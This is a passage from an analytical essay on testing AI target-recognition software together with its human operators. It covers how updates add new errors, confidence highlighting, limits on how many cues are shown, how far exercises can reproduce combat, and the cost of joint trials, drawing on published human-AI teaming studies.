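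The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives more detailed advice. It tells testers to assess training on representative service members, "not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews". A golden crew is picked for its skill, so its results would reveal little about an average crew's. Testers should also check whether operators know the system's limitations, rely on it only as much as its performance justifies, and can understand its output during realistic spikes in workload.

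The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) already calls for representative users, even in operational tests of cybersecurity.

This guidance goes well beyond the safety standard's table for rating software, which requires no evidence about the operator. But the guidebook is only advisory. To assess situational awareness, meaning how well operators understand what is happening around them, it recommends measures that go beyond asking them. It also advises against committing to these measures in a test plan without adequate resources. A programme short of money could follow that advice and learn very little about its operators.

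### Why an update can invalidate the result

A new version of the software can be more accurate and still make the whole system perform worse, because operators have learned when the old version makes mistakes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues demonstrated this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), using a game in which paid online workers inspected objects for defects. An AI that was right 80% of the time judged each object. Workers earned four cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the answer computed correctly and earn nothing. Accepting every AI answer also earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning which kinds of object the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

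Halfway through the 150 rounds, Bansal and colleagues raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better when the new version introduced no new errors. When it got kinds of object wrong that the old version had got right, they did worse than workers who received no update, because they had to relearn its weaknesses.

The same could happen to gunners who know that their recogniser mistakes timber lorries for missile launchers. Suppose an update fixes most of those errors but causes the recogniser to mistake a few mobile cranes for launchers. The software's false-cue rate, f, falls from 0.010 to 0.008, but the gunners trust it on cranes, so h, the share of false cues they act on, rises from 0.10 to 0.20. Wrong engagements then rise from 1.0 to 1.6 per 1,000 non-targets.

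Testers can look for new errors without operators by running the old and new versions of the software on the same stored images. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. When they trained a model to predict hospital deaths and then retrained it on more data, it performed better overall but kept only 40% of its earlier correct answers. They also found that developers could reduce new errors by penalising them during training, at first with little loss of accuracy.

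If a small update creates no new false cues, it seems reasonable to keep the old estimate of h. If it creates some, testers should show them to operators before the update is fielded. The Department of Defense's manual requires test plans to identify the retesting that retrained models need. It also requires a monitoring plan to catch changes that may call for more operational testing, but it doesn't require a new operator trial after every update.

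The estimate can also go out of date even without an update. The Department of Defense's guidebook notes that people often become less engaged with their work as AI takes over their tasks, and suggests re-evaluating both the system and its users after fielding.

### Adding independent information

Information from a source that the software doesn't use should help gunners catch false cues, provided that source doesn't fail in the same scenes as the software. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) tested two such sources in a modified video game. Players guarded a checkpoint and had to shoot enemies but not friends. One source was a device on the rifle that lit up if the player sent a signal while aiming at a friend. The other was a hand-held map that showed where friendly soldiers were. The 24 players,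 who included laboratory staff and students, shot fewer friends and more enemies with either device than without one.

In a second experiment with 24 people, a ten-second delay in the map undid much of the benefit. Players shot significantly more friendly soldiers when the map lagged, even when they knew about the delay. A soldier walking at a normal pace moves about 14 metres in ten seconds, so a player could see a friendly soldier where the map showed nobody. Bryant and Smith note that real tracking systems typically lagged by several minutes. In three minutes, a vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 1.8 kilometres.

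These experiments didn't include a target recogniser, so they don't show that players would have overruled a false cue. Neither device would help identify a farm truck, which doesn't carry a military transponder or appear on a map of friendly forces. An ordinary daylight camera might be more useful.

A second gunner who sees the same box on the same screen as the first is not an independent check, and may add less than a second sensor would. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust (2026)* reports that when a fast AI gave false cues to people with a high workload, their average accuracy fell to 50%. Simulated groups of eight reached only 74%, because the members tended to make the same mistakes, compared with 99% when the AI was right.

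### Judging before seeing the answer

Answering first may be why the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the students who followed an arrow, but the two experiments differed in many other ways.

A 2004 study of radiologists by Zheng and colleagues, summarised by Kneusel and Mozer, gives a more direct comparison. A computer marked suspicious areas on medical images. Marks that appeared after the radiologist's first reading had little effect. When the marks appeared with the image, radiologists did worse, mostly because they missed more of the abnormalities the computer hadn't marked. So judging first protected them from the computer's errors, but it also seems to have removed most of the computer's help.

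A gunner would lose even more, because the main benefit of a cue is that it saves searching. A compromise would be to draw a box around the object but hide its label until the gunner has named it. This works only if a box doesn't already mean "target". The software could also box some vehicles it considers harmless, though the gunner would then have more boxes to check.

Delaying the advice might also help. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* compared instant and delayed advice, but the slower AI was also designed to be more accurate, so the comparison can't show the effect of the delay alone.

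### Showing confidence and softening the highlight

If the display shows the software's confidence, operators can spend more time on doubtful cues. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises Canadian research on rifle-mounted identification aids. In one experiment, people distinguished targets better when a graphic showed the aid's reliability by visibly degrading. Building this information into the aid's own display, rather than showing it separately, also led them to rely on the aid more appropriately.

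A score for each cue should be more useful than a general claim that the software is well tested, which did not help the cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study tell right advice from wrong. But scores can mislead when the software gives a false cue a high score. Suppose a gunner normally approves three of every ten false cues. With scores on the screen, the gunner rejects all seven low-scoring false cues but approves all three high-scoring ones. The gunner works more efficiently but still approves three of the ten, so h is still 0.3.

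Software can also show its confidence through the highlighting. Kneusel and Mozer asked online participants to find a fast-food restaurant in satellite images. "Hard" highlighting drew red boxes around likely places, while "soft" highlighting tinted the image more strongly where the software's confidence was higher. Participants found 71% of the restaurants with soft highlighting, 63% with boxes and 44% with no highlighting. Soft highlighting also helped them find restaurants that the software had scored low.

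But those participants heard a buzzer whenever they clicked on the wrong place, and could then try again. In another experiment, participants had to commit to an answer before getting feedback. They found 34% of the restaurants with soft highlighting, 29% with boxes and 18% with neither. Both kinds of highlighting made them more likely to pick a wrong place when there was no restaurant, with no significant difference between the two. Soft highlighting helped people find targets, but there is no good evidence here that it would lower h.

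Rexwinkle, Moore and colleagues (2019), at the US Army Research Laboratory, recommended placing highlights on the target itself and varying them with the software's certainty. They also recommended testing soldiers with false cues and unmarked targets. But in the Army's later checkpoint experiment, a soft glow did not clearly improve soldiers' decisions.

Making a cue less compelling might reduce h, but it might also make correct cues less helpful. Warden and colleagues describe an earlier study in which soldiers received cues that were right 85% of the time. An arrow in a head-mounted display helped them more than a hand-held display when the cue was right, and misled them more when it was wrong.

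### Training on known errors

Operators need to know when the software tends to be wrong, something the Patriot crews did not know. A general warning that it can be wrong isn't enough, since the students who followed wrong arrows had received one. Feedback after every round taught the workers in Bansal and colleagues' game when to expect errors, and they learned this more easily when the errors followed a simple, consistent rule.

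This suggests that training could help gunners whose recogniser regularly confuses one kind of lorry with a launcher. It would help much less with a neural network whose mistakes depend on some feature of the background that nobody has noticed. An update to the recogniser can also make the training misleading. And it is much harder to learn when a recogniser fails in battle, where gunners may never get feedback, than to learn that a game's AI fails on blue squares.

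### Limiting the number of cues

If cues arrive faster than operators can check them, the system can show only those with the highest scores. Suppose the software produces 480 cues in an hour, of which 96 are real targets, and two operators can check 240. They approve 90% of the real targets they check and 10% of the false ones. If they check half the cues at random and approve the rest unchecked, they will attack about 91 real targets and 211 other vehicles. If the system shows them only the 240 highest-scoring cues, 80 of which are real targets, they will attack 72 real targets and 16 other vehicles. The limit therefore prevents 195 wrong attacks, but the army attacks 19 fewer real targets.

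This benefit depends on informative scores and on unseen cues expiring without an attack. The experimental support is indirect. According to Kneusel and Mozer, Zheng and colleagues found in 2001 that radiologists did better with software that marked 90% of abnormalities and made one false mark for every two images. They did worse when the software missed more abnormalities or made more false marks, mainly because they overlooked unmarked abnormalities. A stricter threshold would reduce false marks but leave more targets for operators to find on their own.

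### Can an exercise reproduce combat?

Nobody in such trials expects to die, so the results may not hold in combat. A gunner who rejects nine out of ten false cues in an exercise might approve half of them under fire. Bryant describes a model in which fatigue and fear change how much evidence a soldier needs before treating someone as hostile. A frightened soldier may therefore shoot sooner, even if they see just as well.

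Exercises can be hard to use even for ordinary measurements. The researchers on Bryant's project planned a field trial but abandoned it because they couldn't find an exercise that allowed enough experimental control. Organisers had training goals to meet and were reluctant to change their plans. At one large exercise in Florida in 2008, the forward air controllers, who are key decision makers in identifying targets, helped to run the event instead of taking part, so they produced no data.

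A defender of joint trials can reply that software tests have the same gap. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that an AI model is likely to behave significantly differently in a laboratory than in real use. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance. Armed forces still test software despite this gap, so it would be odd for them to stop testing operators because of it.

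That is a good argument for running the trials, but the gap is harder to close for operators than for software. Testers can replay footage from a real battle to the software, which will process it exactly as it would have in the battle, but replaying it to a gunner doesn't recreate the fear of being there. Results from operators therefore need a larger safety margin. A programme that measures an h of 0.1 could plan for 0.3 and run 900 error-free software trials instead of 300.

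Testers can also measure how quickly h rises as conditions get worse. If h doubles when gunners are tired and have half the time, testers can't assume that the figure for rested gunners will hold in combat. The 12 soldiers in the live-fire experiment in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* worked under time stress and with reduced vision, so testers can safely create some of this pressure. After fielding, recorded approvals would show whether operators are deciding faster than they did in the trial.

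### What the trials cost and save

Bryant's project spent about $385,000 over three years on literature reviews, modelling and several experiments. This is only a rough guide to the cost of a joint trial, because the project was not a certification trial. Suppose a joint trial cost the same and found an h of 0.1. The software would then need 300 error-free trials instead of 3,000, so the joint trial would pay for itself if each avoided software trial would have cost more than about $143. The break-even cost would be about $257 with an h of 0.5, and about $1,600 with an h of 0.92.

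A field trial with a different vehicle in a different place could easily cost more than $143, while running the software on one more stored image would cost almost nothing. But somebody has to collect and label those images, and the joint trial also needs them to supply the software's own false cues. If the programme doesn't already have them, collecting them could use up the whole saving. The programme might still save money on analysing the software's design and code, although that analysis may reveal little about a neural network.

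Each software update needs new testing, whether or not there is an operator. Comparing versions on stored images would reduce the cost, because only updates that introduce new errors would need new operator trials.

Programme managers still have a financial incentive to skip the joint trial. They have to pay for it before they know h, and a bad result means paying for more software trials as well. It costs nothing to assume that the operator is attentive, so managers are unlikely to run joint trials unless somebody outside the programme requires them.
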